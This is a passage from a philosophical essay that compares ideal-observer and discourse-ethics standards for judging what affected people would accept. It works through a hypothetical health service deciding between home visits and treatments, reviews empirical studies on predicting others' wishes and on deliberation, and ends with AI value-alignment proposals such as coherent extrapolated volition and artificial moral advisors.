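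The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Christopher McMahon's version of this objection, which distinguishes two senses in which people can judge a norm together. In the weak sense, each person reaches a view independently and the views agree. In the strong sense, there is no judgment until everyone makes it jointly. The weak sense gives participation no special role, because each person could have judged the norm alone. McMahon thinks that Habermas needs the strong sense, and that it is incoherent. If all 120 people suspended judgment until they had heard everyone else's verdict, nobody would have a verdict to give.

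He also argues that on the strong view nobody could break a valid norm, because the first deviation would end the agreement and with it the norm's validity. This argument looks weaker, because people often break rules they accept. The man who agrees to give up his visits and then quietly arranges to keep his own has failed to live up to his agreement, but he hasn't withdrawn it. Raising a new objection would be different, because it would reopen the question.

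There is a middle case between the two senses, in which people can arrive with provisional views, change them as they listen, and wait before claiming that the matter is settled. People on ordinary committees do this all the time. Their conclusion can be a joint result because some of the reasons for it first arose during the discussion. The man came up with "nobody should spend their whole life being helped without offering anything" because a patient wouldn't accept his first answer, so the manager couldn't have learned it from him beforehand.

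So the arithmetic comparison holds for reasons that already exist. Their force doesn't depend on who considers them, and an observer who had them all would lack nothing. The comparison is less convincing for reasons that depend on how people interpret what they need, if they haven't yet settled on an interpretation. An observer theorist can say that her observer foresees every interpretation they might reach. But they might reach any of several, depending on who spoke to whom, and the theorist would then need a way to choose among them. If she chose the one they would reach under the best conditions, she would be using the participant standard.

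Anyone less than ideal also faces a practical problem with forecasts. In Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, Apel points out that people react to predictions about themselves once they know about them. Marx predicted that workers would become steadily poorer, and Apel thinks the prediction failed because workers reacted by forming trade unions and governments reacted by bringing in reforms. If the manager tells the 120 that he has worked out their discussion and that it ends with everyone accepting the sensors, some will refuse because he presumed to know, and others will give in because the matter seems closed. He could keep the forecast to himself, but then nobody could correct it. The same problem would arise if a computer program had produced the forecast.

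Apel contrasts planning that treats people's behaviour as calculable with planning that relies on constantly consulting them. He admits that the second kind may look utopian, but he thinks existing institutions approximate it in places. For example, he argues that majority decisions in a legislature are not merely arbitrary, because the procedure examines and mediates between the interests people can defend by argument. A health service that can't get 120 people to agree might still take a vote after a proper debate, provided it doesn't present the result as unanimous.

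### Speaking for people who cannot speak

Some of those affected can't take part however well the service organises the meeting. Several of the 100 are confused or gravely ill. Others whose interests are at stake haven't been born, and other decisions will affect infants and animals. Habermas's rules open the discussion to everyone competent to speak and act, but his principle of universalization requires acceptance by everybody concerned. Somebody has to represent those who can't speak if they count among those concerned, and they would have no protection if they didn't count.

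This is more urgent when the people present actually agree, because their agreement may harm those who are absent. The 100, the 20 and the manager could all be content if the service kept the visits, paid for the treatments and borrowed the money, leaving the repayments to whoever needs care in fifteen years. In Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, Apel distinguishes a possible consensus of everyone concerned from the "factual consensus of limited interest groups" that leaves a third party worse off. We can tell that this deal is the second kind only by asking what people who aren't in the room would say about it.

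Habermas calls argument on behalf of others advocatory discourse. He used the idea in *Legitimation Crisis*, where the critic simulates a discussion between groups in conflict, and stressed that the results could only be hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that once he allows this, the contrast he draws between discourse and solitary judgment nearly disappears. In the extreme case, only two people actually talk, and they imagine the part of everyone else, including the unborn.

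That is fair about the extreme case, but most discussions have many real participants and only a few absent ones, and an advocate can do things that a single judge doesn't. Suppose one of the 100 has advanced dementia. His sister speaks for him and says he never liked strangers in the house. The care worker says that every Tuesday he is standing at the window by half past nine. The sister hadn't known this, and she can ask whether he does it on Wednesdays as well. Each of them has one person's interests to look after and can challenge the other's account of him, whereas a manager who imagines all 120 people has nobody to challenge him.

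A well-informed observer could still say that this is merely a good way of collecting evidence, and here I think she would be right. Habermas says that agreement in a discourse depends on the "nonsubstitutable" yes or no of each individual. The sister can describe her brother's interests, defend them and refuse a bad offer, but she can't substitute her yes for his. Habermas argued against the observer that people can't give themselves a rule if someone else's approval makes it right. The same objection applies when an advocate approves on a man's behalf, because the only approval is someone else's.

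How much this matters depends on whether the absent person will ever be able to answer. A patient who is unconscious after an operation may wake next week and say whether her husband spoke for her correctly. An infant will be able to judge in twenty years. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas applied this idea to changing the genes of embryos. He thought that parents and doctors may presume the future person's consent only to prevent extreme evils that we can expect everybody to reject, such as a severe inherited disease, and not to pursue their own idea of a gifted child. If the person could one day dispute what an advocate claims for them, the advocate should keep to claims they are very unlikely to dispute.

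People who live a century from now will be able to judge what we did, but too late to persuade us to do otherwise. Their advocates can follow the same policy and concentrate on harms that hardly anyone would accept, such as poisoned water. They have less basis for claims about future people's tastes. Even the people who will be housebound in ten years are difficult to consult. Most of them can still walk to the shops, and if the service asked them about home visits, they would have to imagine a life they don't yet know.

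Animals cannot take part in discussions about how people should treat them. In his essays of 1991, Habermas suggested that we have duties to animals that resemble moral duties, because we interact with them and they can suffer at our hands, though the relation isn't between equals. Scanlon considered letting a trustee object to principles on an animal's behalf. Both proposals give people a reason to ask what is good for the animal, but people cannot settle what a dog needs by reinterpreting its needs in discussion. It has to be comfortable, fed and not frightened, and those who argue about its needs can only be right or wrong. For animals, then, the participant standard adds nothing to the careful evidence and impartial concern that the ideal observer was supposed to have. A defender of discourse ethics could accept this and say that the theory covers what speakers owe one another, but she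 would then need another theory for beings that cannot speak.

### When imagining the discussion is enough

An imagined discussion is better at ruling plans out than at approving them. One decisive objection is enough to defeat a rule, and the manager can often think of it himself. If someone suggests ending the visits only for people who have complained about the service, he doesn't need a meeting to discover what they would say. To approve a rule, he would have to know that none of the 120 has a good objection that hasn't occurred to him. Suppose he understands people so well that for each of them there is only a 1 per cent chance of such an objection. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one person has one is

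1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70.

The chances wouldn't be independent, since many of the 100 may share the same unnoticed need. He would then be less likely to have missed anything, but anything he had missed would be more likely to affect many people at once.

He can also go wrong when he rejects a plan on somebody's behalf. Some of the 100 may be tired of a stranger coming in every week and glad to have a sensor instead. If he refuses the plan out of kindness, because he imagines they would all be lonely, he still makes the mistake Habermas warned about.

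Small decisions don't need a meeting. If the service wants to buy a faster blood pressure cuff, the manager can imagine the likely objections, ask one or two care workers and order it. He can also rely on imagination when the relevant needs are obvious and nearly universal. He doesn't have to ask whether people would object to losing their visits without notice, because almost everyone wants to know when the person they are expecting isn't coming.

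The main proposal is different. Its effects depend on what each visit does for a particular person, which the file doesn't record and many of the 100 have never put into words. Their interests also conflict with those of the 20, so if the manager misjudged one group, the decision would shift towards the other. He also prefers one of the answers because it would balance his budget. A planner in that position who says that everybody would have agreed is asking people to trust his judgment where they have reason to doubt it.

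All 120 people could really take part without meeting in one hall. The care workers could discuss a draft rule with each of the 100 at home, while somebody else talks to the patients. Each side could then answer the other's objections, and the draft could go round again. People would be arguing through intermediaries, who would have some influence over the messages they carried. But the man could still reply to what a patient had actually said, and see whether his reply had changed the draft.

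This would take perhaps three months, during which the 20 would go without treatment. A patient could reasonably object to a procedure that lets the 100 keep what they have during the discussions. The service might therefore have to start treating the most urgent cases before anyone has agreed, based on what it imagines the others would say.

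## What experiments and field studies show about outsiders and participants

If the service started treatment early, it would be acting on a guess about what other people would say. Psychologists and medical researchers have measured how accurate such guesses are, usually by asking one person to predict another's answers and comparing the prediction with what the other person actually says. These results can't refute the ideal observer standard, because an ideal observer by definition makes no mistakes about other people, and a badly run meeting can't refute the standard of ideal discourse either. But a health service has to rely on real managers and real meetings, so it needs to know how far each falls short of the ideal.

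### Imagining and asking

Hare's archangel and Harsanyi's judge both imagine themselves in other people's positions, and most of us expect this to help. For *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described several tests of social judgment to 336 people online. About two thirds predicted that participants who imagined themselves in the other person's position would do better than those who got no special instructions.

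The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, people judged what strangers were feeling from their faces, eyes or posture, or whether a smile was genuine or an answer true. In most of the others, they predicted what a partner or a new acquaintance would think of films, jokes, activities or opinions. Across all the experiments, imagining being the other person slightly lowered accuracy, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32), though many individual experiments showed no clear difference. Imagining tended to make people's guesses less self-centred but no more accurate.

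The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. People who used any method they liked got an average of 4.9 predictions exactly right. People who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were living it, averaged 3.95. People who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements averaged 8.6. The difference between the first two groups' scores could be due to chance, but the imaginers' predictions were also further from their partners' answers on average, and that difference was statistically significant.

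Hardly anyone could tell how well they had done. Across all groups, people thought they had got about 14 right, but the average was about 6. Epley and Eyal's later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, concludes that imagining is likely to help only in very specific circumstances, and that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works. So if the manager imagines the man with the tea and feels sure he has understood him, that confidence is poor evidence that he has.

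These results support Habermas's complaint about role taking that each person does alone, though observer theorists can also tell the manager to ask people. The couples had an easier task than the health service because the statements were about opinions, which the partners could report.

### Relatives who decide for patients

When patients can't make their own decisions, most American states direct doctors to a relative, unless the patient has already named somebody. This surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers describe a situation, such as a coma from which recovery is unlikely, and ask patients which treatments they would want. Surrogates separately predict the patients' answers.

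In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were correct about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin.

The same group then tried a crude rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of the cases it covered, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases, which were probably easier than average (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*).

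Surrogates may score highly only because most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Their surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the answers correctly, but someone who had said yes every time would have scored 97.5 per cent. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused. The man with the tea most needs an advocate if he wants something unusual, and this evidence suggests that an advocate may be least reliable in that case.

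Some of the mistakes may come from the surrogates' own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that surrogates can know their partner's wishes and still decide differently because they feel differently about risk. Someone who imagines another person's situation in Smith's first way, by picturing how they themselves would feel in it, would make the same error.

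The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found that it didn't, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and another in which hearing the patient talk about their values helped. In the couples experiment, people who could ask their partner about only half of the statements improved on those but not on the rest, which may explain the mixed results. A mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to be a burden may not have told her much about whether she would want a ventilator. Knowing someone's life story doesn't seem to make up for what wasn't discussed either, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*.

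Even when patients say clearly what they want, their medical records may not reflect it. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites research in which the orders in the record agreed with patients' stated wishes only 30.2 per cent of the time.

If a better version of the rule outperformed relatives, should doctors use it instead? Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision is made or who makes it, and say that patients' own views on this should count. A defender of the ideal observer would have reason to prefer the more accurate method. Under discourse ethics, neither method is enough, because neither a rule nor a relative can give the patient's own agreement.

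### What the sheep farmers knew

Officials often need to know how people do things as well as what they want. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on interviews with Cumbrian sheep farmers about their dealings with government scientists. Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026) follows the case to its end in 2012.

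The scientists began by saying that there would be no effects. Then samples of Cumbrian lamb showed 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, when the limit was 1,000, and on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. Three weeks looked generous. A lamb gets rid of about half its caesium every 12 days, so after 21 days a lamb that took in no more would have gone from 1,500 to

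1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12) ≈ 446.

But the lambs did take in more caesium. The scientists had assumed that it would bind to the soil and stay out of the new grass, as it does in lowland clay. The hill soil is acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile and gets back into the grass. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions had come to cover about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep.

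Listening to the farmers would not have corrected that mistake, because they didn't know how caesium behaves in peat. But they did know about sheep, which mattered when the scientists tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. The scientists spread bentonite on hillside plots and fenced sheep in. The farmers told them that sheep used to roaming the open hill would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored this, and later quietly gave up the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

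The officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs until the levels fell. A hill farm doesn't have enough valley grass for that. Farmers decide when to sell by weighing prices, pasture, disease, the condition of the ewes and their need for cash. Some who waited as advised missed the period for claiming compensation.

Nisbet writes that the farmers pass their expertise from one generation to the next by word of mouth and apprenticeship, not in writing. It therefore wouldn't have appeared in a file, but the farmers could say what was wrong with the fence as soon as somebody proposed it. This fits Habermas's view that people become aware of background knowledge when a problem disturbs it. The case also shows that having the right people speak isn't enough if the others don't take them seriously.

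Something similar happened in Cumbria during the 2001 foot and mouth epidemic. One person interviewed for *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* described officials searching by helicopter for half a million sheep that didn't exist. They were using a count from June two years earlier, but there are far fewer sheep in May, during lambing time. The army instead looked for somebody who knew the farms.

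Both studies rely on interviews held after the event, when people naturally remember the warnings that came true, and neither includes a count of local warnings that proved wrong. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, an unfriendly review of a book modelled on Wynne's study, calls findings of this sort consistent and "hardly surprising". The fence experiment is stronger evidence than the rest because the farmers gave their reasons before it failed.

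The restrictions lasted much longer than anyone had expected. From August 1986 farmers could sell live sheep after having them tested, and those above the limit were marked with paint. The farmers helped with the measurements and came to trust local scientists who were open about what they didn't know, but they did not come to trust the central ministry. In 1997 scientists discussed alternatives to testing with farmers and other groups, and many proposals failed because somebody had a good objection. For the first 20 years the people in these discussions favoured carrying on as before.

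The testing ended only after expert thinking changed. New international guidance in 2007 and 2009 recommended assessing the dose people actually receive, not only the caesium in each kilogram of meat. On that measure, even people who ate a lot of the lamb would get at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the usual reference level. After a public consultation, the government lifted the last restrictions in June 2012. The farmers could not have supplied this calculation, but they did supply the point about the fence, which the scientists could not have.

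### Whose rating of an illness to use

Events showed that the farmers were right about the fence. When people disagree about how bad it is to live with an illness, it is much harder to test who is right.

Patients usually rate their own health higher than the public rates the same condition from a description. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a large study of people with chronic low back pain, found a gap of 0.069 on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. That is more than twice the smallest difference that matters to such patients. The study cites an analysis of 30 other studies that found a gap in the same direction. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* reports that an earlier, smaller analysis found no significant difference.

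Such a gap, 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, could easily decide the home-visits case. Suppose the public's ratings imply that treatment would give each of the 20 patients a gain of 12 points, or 240 in total, but the patients rate their present health 6.9 points higher than the public does. By their ratings, treatment would give each of them only 5.1 points, or 102 in total, which is less than the 200 that the others would lose. If patients' ratings are used, the better people cope with an illness, the weaker their claim to treatment seems. The public's ratings strengthen the case for curing an illness, but they make the lives of people who can't be cured look less worth prolonging, as in Young's example of Oregon.

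One explanation for the gap is that outsiders are mistaken. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments, describes how people who imagine having an illness focus on what they would lose and forget what would stay the same. *Adaptation and illness severity* reports that disabled people say they are about as happy as other people, and that healthy people underestimate how much they would adapt.

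Peter Ubel and colleagues tested these ideas in 2005. They asked healthy people to recall an upsetting event and how their feelings about it had changed over time. Afterwards, the participants rated life with paraplegia higher. Exercises that drew attention to the unaffected parts of life made little difference. It seems that people know from their own lives that strong feelings fade, but don't think of this when they imagine a disability.

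In another study from 2005, Jason Riis, Ubel and others used handheld computers to ask 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 similar healthy people about their mood at intervals for a week. They found no reliable difference between the two groups, although healthy people had predicted that dialysis would make them much less happy. Patients have less room to overstate their happiness when they report their mood at the moment than when they answer a general question about their life, though both kinds of answer depend on what people are willing to say.

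The other explanation is that patients have adapted in ways that hide a loss. *Whom should we ask?* quotes the philosopher Paul Menzel on patients whose happiness becomes "a function only of what they come to see as achievable". The woman who has spent years trying not to be a nuisance may be one of them. People also don't always adapt fully. Richard Lucas used German and British surveys that had followed people since before they became disabled, and found that their life satisfaction fell and mostly stayed lower.

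Mill would have asked people who knew both conditions. In 2006 Dylan Smith, Ubel and others asked current and former patients about life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Current patients rated that life higher than the public did. Former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, rated it about as low as the public did. They may have remembered the bag as worse than it was, or they may have seen more clearly how much worse it had made their lives. Sobel asks why the final judgment of the adviser with amnesia should have authority, and the same question applies to these former patients.

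Ubel's exercise shows that outsiders make some mistakes of their own. But no experiment can show whether someone who has learned to want less has lost anything by it, because that depends on what is good for people, which both standards leave their judge to decide.

### Predicting one's own future

The 100 know what the visits are like, but they too have to imagine life without them. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked university lecturers how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure. The lecturers expected the decision to make a large difference, but among people who had already been through it, those denied tenure were not much less happy than those who got it.

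Many later studies found the same tendency to overestimate how strong feelings will be and how long they will last. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that some of the effect comes from how people interpret the questions. People may predict how they will feel about the event, but report afterwards how they feel in general. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson disputed this, so the size of the error is uncertain.

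If people who think about the loss of their visits exaggerate it, the true figure for them may be closer to 2 than to 3. A man who has never thought about what the tea does for him will leave it out and may underestimate the loss. So two neighbours could err in opposite directions about losing the same visit. By talking to each other they may notice what they have overlooked, but they won't learn how soon they would get used to a Tuesday without the visit.

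This is a problem for (U), which asks participants to accept a rule's foreseeable consequences for each of them. An ideal observer would foresee those consequences correctly, but the manager trying to estimate the observer's verdict has to make the same forecasts as the 100, with less knowledge of their lives.

### Who speaks at a meeting

Discussion can only correct mistakes if people say what they know. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether women and men speak equally when they make a decision together. They randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose a fair rule for sharing money its members would earn later. Some groups decided by majority vote and others had to be unanimous. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, and the researchers recorded each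 person separately to measure how long they spoke.

If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have had 20 per cent of the time. Karpowitz and colleagues found these average shares in the mixed groups:

| Women in the group | Majority vote: each woman | Majority vote: each man | Unanimous vote: each woman | Unanimous vote: each man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
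| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

When the group decided by majority vote, a lone woman spoke for about 60 per cent as long as each of the men. When the decision had to be unanimous, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, presumably because the others needed her vote. But unanimity also encouraged outnumbered men to speak, and a lone man among four women spoke for 29 per cent of the time. Differences in people's views on sharing the money didn't explain the pattern. The more someone spoke, the more likely the others were to name them as the most influential member.

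Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when women were few and groups decided by majority rule, women also suffered more from interruptions and then lost influence, even in their own eyes. The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. *Speaking while female and at a disadvantage* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016) reports that in the researchers' study of school boards, outnumbered women spoke less than their share 88 per cent of the time, while outnumbered men did not.

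Everyone in the experiment had the same right to speak, so the results show that Habermas's condition of an equal chance to contribute may achieve little in practice. The results give more support to his other requirement, because people are harder to ignore when everyone's acceptance is needed. The participants were all white Americans with nothing to fear from one another, whereas the 100 depend on the service and might well hold back more. But the man needs only a minute to explain the tea, so an unequal share of the time matters less than whether he gets that minute without interruption.

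A manager who skips the meeting and uses consultation records to estimate what the ideal observer would judge still has the problem, because the people who said least will take up the least space in the records.

### What discussion does to opinions

People may also leave a discussion with worse opinions than they had before. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each of the ten small groups came from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. After talking, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in what members wrote down privately. Members of the same group also disagreed less with each other.

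This is partly because people in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. This complicates a suggestion from Carmita Wood's case, that people who share an experience may need to talk among themselves before they meet everyone else. If the 100 met separately, they might find words for what the visits do for them, but they might also persuade each other that the patients could easily wait.

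Mixed groups do better when they are more carefully organised. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, a random sample of the public reads balanced material, talks in small groups with a moderator and puts questions to experts. Participants then answer privately and don't have to reach agreement. In September 2019 a poll called America in One Room brought 523 voters together for four days. On most of the proposals that had divided Republicans and Democrats most sharply, the two sides moved closer together, compared with a control group of 844 people who didn't attend.

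In 2022, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues examined the small groups in 21 polls, since the result of any one poll might have been due to chance. They found that the groups did not regularly move towards extremes, or towards the opinions of men or of richer and better-educated members. Fishkin has an interest in the method's success, but the results show that the Colorado effect isn't inevitable.

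It is less clear that talking causes the improvement. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury that considered the future of a rough road through the Queensland rainforest. The jurors' opinions changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer think the jurors did much of their deliberating in their own heads, by imagining the various positions. If so, an observer theorist can say the jurors mainly needed to be better informed.

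Most people in a deliberative poll also have no special stake in the question. If the health service held one on the home visits and drew its sample from the whole town, the sample might include none of the 100 or the 20. They would be closer to Frazer's bystanders than to Habermas's participants, except that they would have time to learn about the case and would have to listen to each other. The service could invite some of the 100 and the 20 to speak to them. The man with the tea could then explain himself to people who gain nothing from either plan, but they would still be deciding for him.

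## Proposals to extrapolate or consult human values for AI

Designers of artificial intelligence face a version of the manager's problem. A system that acts for many people needs a standard for what they would want or accept, and researchers call the task of giving it one "alignment". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the task into a technical part, getting a machine to act reliably on a set of values, and a normative part, choosing the values. He doubts that designers can finish the technical part first and add whatever values they like later. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This resembles utilitarianism, so it may be easier to build a machine that adds up gains and losses, as Harsanyi's judge does, than one that respects rights or recognises a good reason to object.

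Having a machine copy what people do doesn't avoid normative questions, because somebody has to decide whose behaviour it should copy, and the people it copies may be wrong.

Suppose the health service hands the decision about home visits to an AI system. Some designers would have the system work out what better-informed versions of the 120 people would want. Others would have it simulate a negotiation among them, or help the real people reach an agreement.

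### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he asked what we should want a machine far more intelligent than us to do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. This applies the idea behind full-information accounts of a person's good to a machine's instructions.

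The machine would start from a complete readout of each person's brain, or an approximate model of their mind. It would then run a procedure that Yudkowsky calls the dynamic, and openly describes as "something complicated", to infer what the person would want under better conditions. He gives four:

- If we knew more, we would not make Fred's mistake about the box.
- If we thought faster, we would find better means to our ends. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought.
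- If we were more the people we wished we were, some of our desires would drop out. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he himself believes never justifies killing. The machine should not count that decision as part of his volition.
- If we "had grown up farther together", we would have influenced one another. Yudkowsky doesn't want the machine to predict what each of us would become alone in a padded cell. It has to extrapolate our dealings with other people, partly for accuracy and partly because he thinks social life helps to make people nicer.

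The last condition adds an imagined social process to what otherwise looks like an observer theory. Firth's observer reacts to what she knows, whereas this machine has no reaction of its own and predicts how informed people would react after living and arguing together. This process is close to the discussion Habermas imagined in *Legitimation Crisis*, and Lukes's question about who the imagined people are applies here too. The machine may leave out social influences that it judges not worth extrapolating, such as the appeal of bad television, so these people would grow up in a community somewhat different from ours. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the social condition less prominence. It lists knowing everything the AI knows, thinking as fast as it does, and having perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, all of which one person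 could have alone.

People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict, and Yudkowsky wants the machine to act only where they cohere. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. Three things make an extrapolated wish count for less. "Spread" means that the machine can't predict what the person would want. "Muddle" means that the wish contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now.

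The brain readout's great advantage for the home visits is that it could take in unspoken knowledge more directly than any other proposal here. The man with the tea has never told anyone what the visit does for him, but a good enough model of his mind would presumably include it, along with the habits and skills he couldn't describe. But the machine might later discount some of what it found. The woman who doesn't want to be a nuisance may worry about being a burden when the visitor comes and feel miserable when nobody does. That is muddle in Yudkowsky's sense, so her opposition to the plan could count for less because dependence has left her conflicted. The machine might first extrapolate her into someone who no longer worries about being a burden, but it would then be consulting a rather different woman.

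As a precaution, Yudkowsky would have the machine require much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them out of one. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This matches the manager's experience that an imagined discussion is more useful for ruling plans out than for approving them. The machine should also stop and call a programmer, or shut down, if people's wishes are too confused to extrapolate.

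Yudkowsky is stricter about human helpers. He thinks a friend shouldn't extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to machines. But if we respect Fred's refusal because human predictions about him are unreliable, we would need evidence that the machine's predictions are better before we let it override him, and much of that evidence would have to come from Fred. Arbital accordingly reserves the proposal for people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced system on complicated targets.

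Gabriel raises two further difficulties. First, a rational and fully informed person can still want to hurt somebody. Yudkowsky's third condition addresses this for people who wish they were kinder, but not for people who are content to be cruel. Second, Gabriel classes the proposal with methods that combine many people's views into one. Such methods face impossibility results from voting theory, which show that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of mild conditions. Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to name what he wants from such a rule, but his definition doesn't include a way to calculate it.

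### An advisor for one person

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose a more modest design, closer to Firth's, in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the observation that people often fail to live up to their own principles. Someone who cares about the environment may put a paper cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. The proposed software would take in information from her surroundings, organise it according to the values she has given it, and recommend the option that best fits those values. Like Firth's observer, it would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent.

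Unlike Firth's ideal observer, Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor wouldn't be omniscient, so it would use the user's principles to pick out the relevant facts. Its advice would have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", and two users with different principles may get opposite advice about the same case. The design therefore gives up Firth's absolutism. Giubilini and Savulescu consider this a gain because it respects the user's autonomy.

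In the home-visits case, the user would be the manager. If he told the advisor that he wanted to prevent falls and treat the most urgent cases first, it would report accurately on both. Neither principle makes the tea relevant, so nothing would prompt the advisor to look for it. The advisor would correct his arithmetic and reduce the influence of his mood, but it would overlook the tea, as he does, and he might trust the answer more because a machine had checked it.

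Most people have no explicit moral theory, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor could ask the user what he thinks about various situations, infer his principles from the answers, and propose criteria he hadn't considered. It might propose "avoid leaving people isolated," and the manager might well choose it. The two authors also suggest linking the advisor to people close to the user, so that it can remind him, for example, that his partner is a vegetarian when he books a restaurant. If the manager linked it to all 120 people, it would receive input from those his decision affects. But it would then hold 121 sets of values, and a tool designed to apply one person's principles need not include a way to settle conflicts among them.

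Researchers are still developing the idea. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes a version that uses several large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) reports a common criticism that such advisors treat moral principles as stable and universal, although people's values change with their experience and the company they keep. Some of these critics want the software to question its users and help them reflect, without telling them what is right. The manager might learn more from a program that asked him when he last went on a visit than from one that ranked his options.

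### Doubts about a hidden agreement

Extrapolating human values can suggest that people fundamentally agree and quarrel mainly because they misunderstand the facts or themselves. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject this view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They associate the approach with Yudkowsky and describe it as a search for an objective that "everyone's better self would endorse". In their view, people want different things, and argument won't remove all the differences. Societies hold together by settling conflicts through such means as laws, customs and a shared sense of what is appropriate. An attempt to align everybody may therefore end with one group imposing its values on the others.

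This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that the hidden agreement exists, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal, because his machine is supposed to leave options open when people's extrapolated wishes diverge. A patient and the man with the tea may both understand the situation perfectly and still want the same budget spent differently. The worry about imposition remains, since somebody still has to decide how far to extrapolate and how much disagreement to tolerate.

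Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to somebody in conversation. Nobody can state an implicit norm precisely, but people recognise when someone breaks it. Researchers once expected to have trouble teaching a cleaning robot that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. It turned out that language models could already make this distinction, because they were trained on so much human writing.

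So some background knowledge can reach a machine without anyone stating it as a rule. A language model asked about home visits might well mention loneliness or the pleasure of having a guest, neither of which appears on the service's form. But it would be drawing on what people have written about other visits. Like an imaginative care worker, it could suggest that a housebound man might like to be the host, but it couldn't tell from the file whether this man does. The norms that matter to him may also be very local. Leibo and colleagues note that what is appropriate between friends depends on their history, as when they take turns to pay for dinner, and nobody has written down the history this man shares with his visitor.

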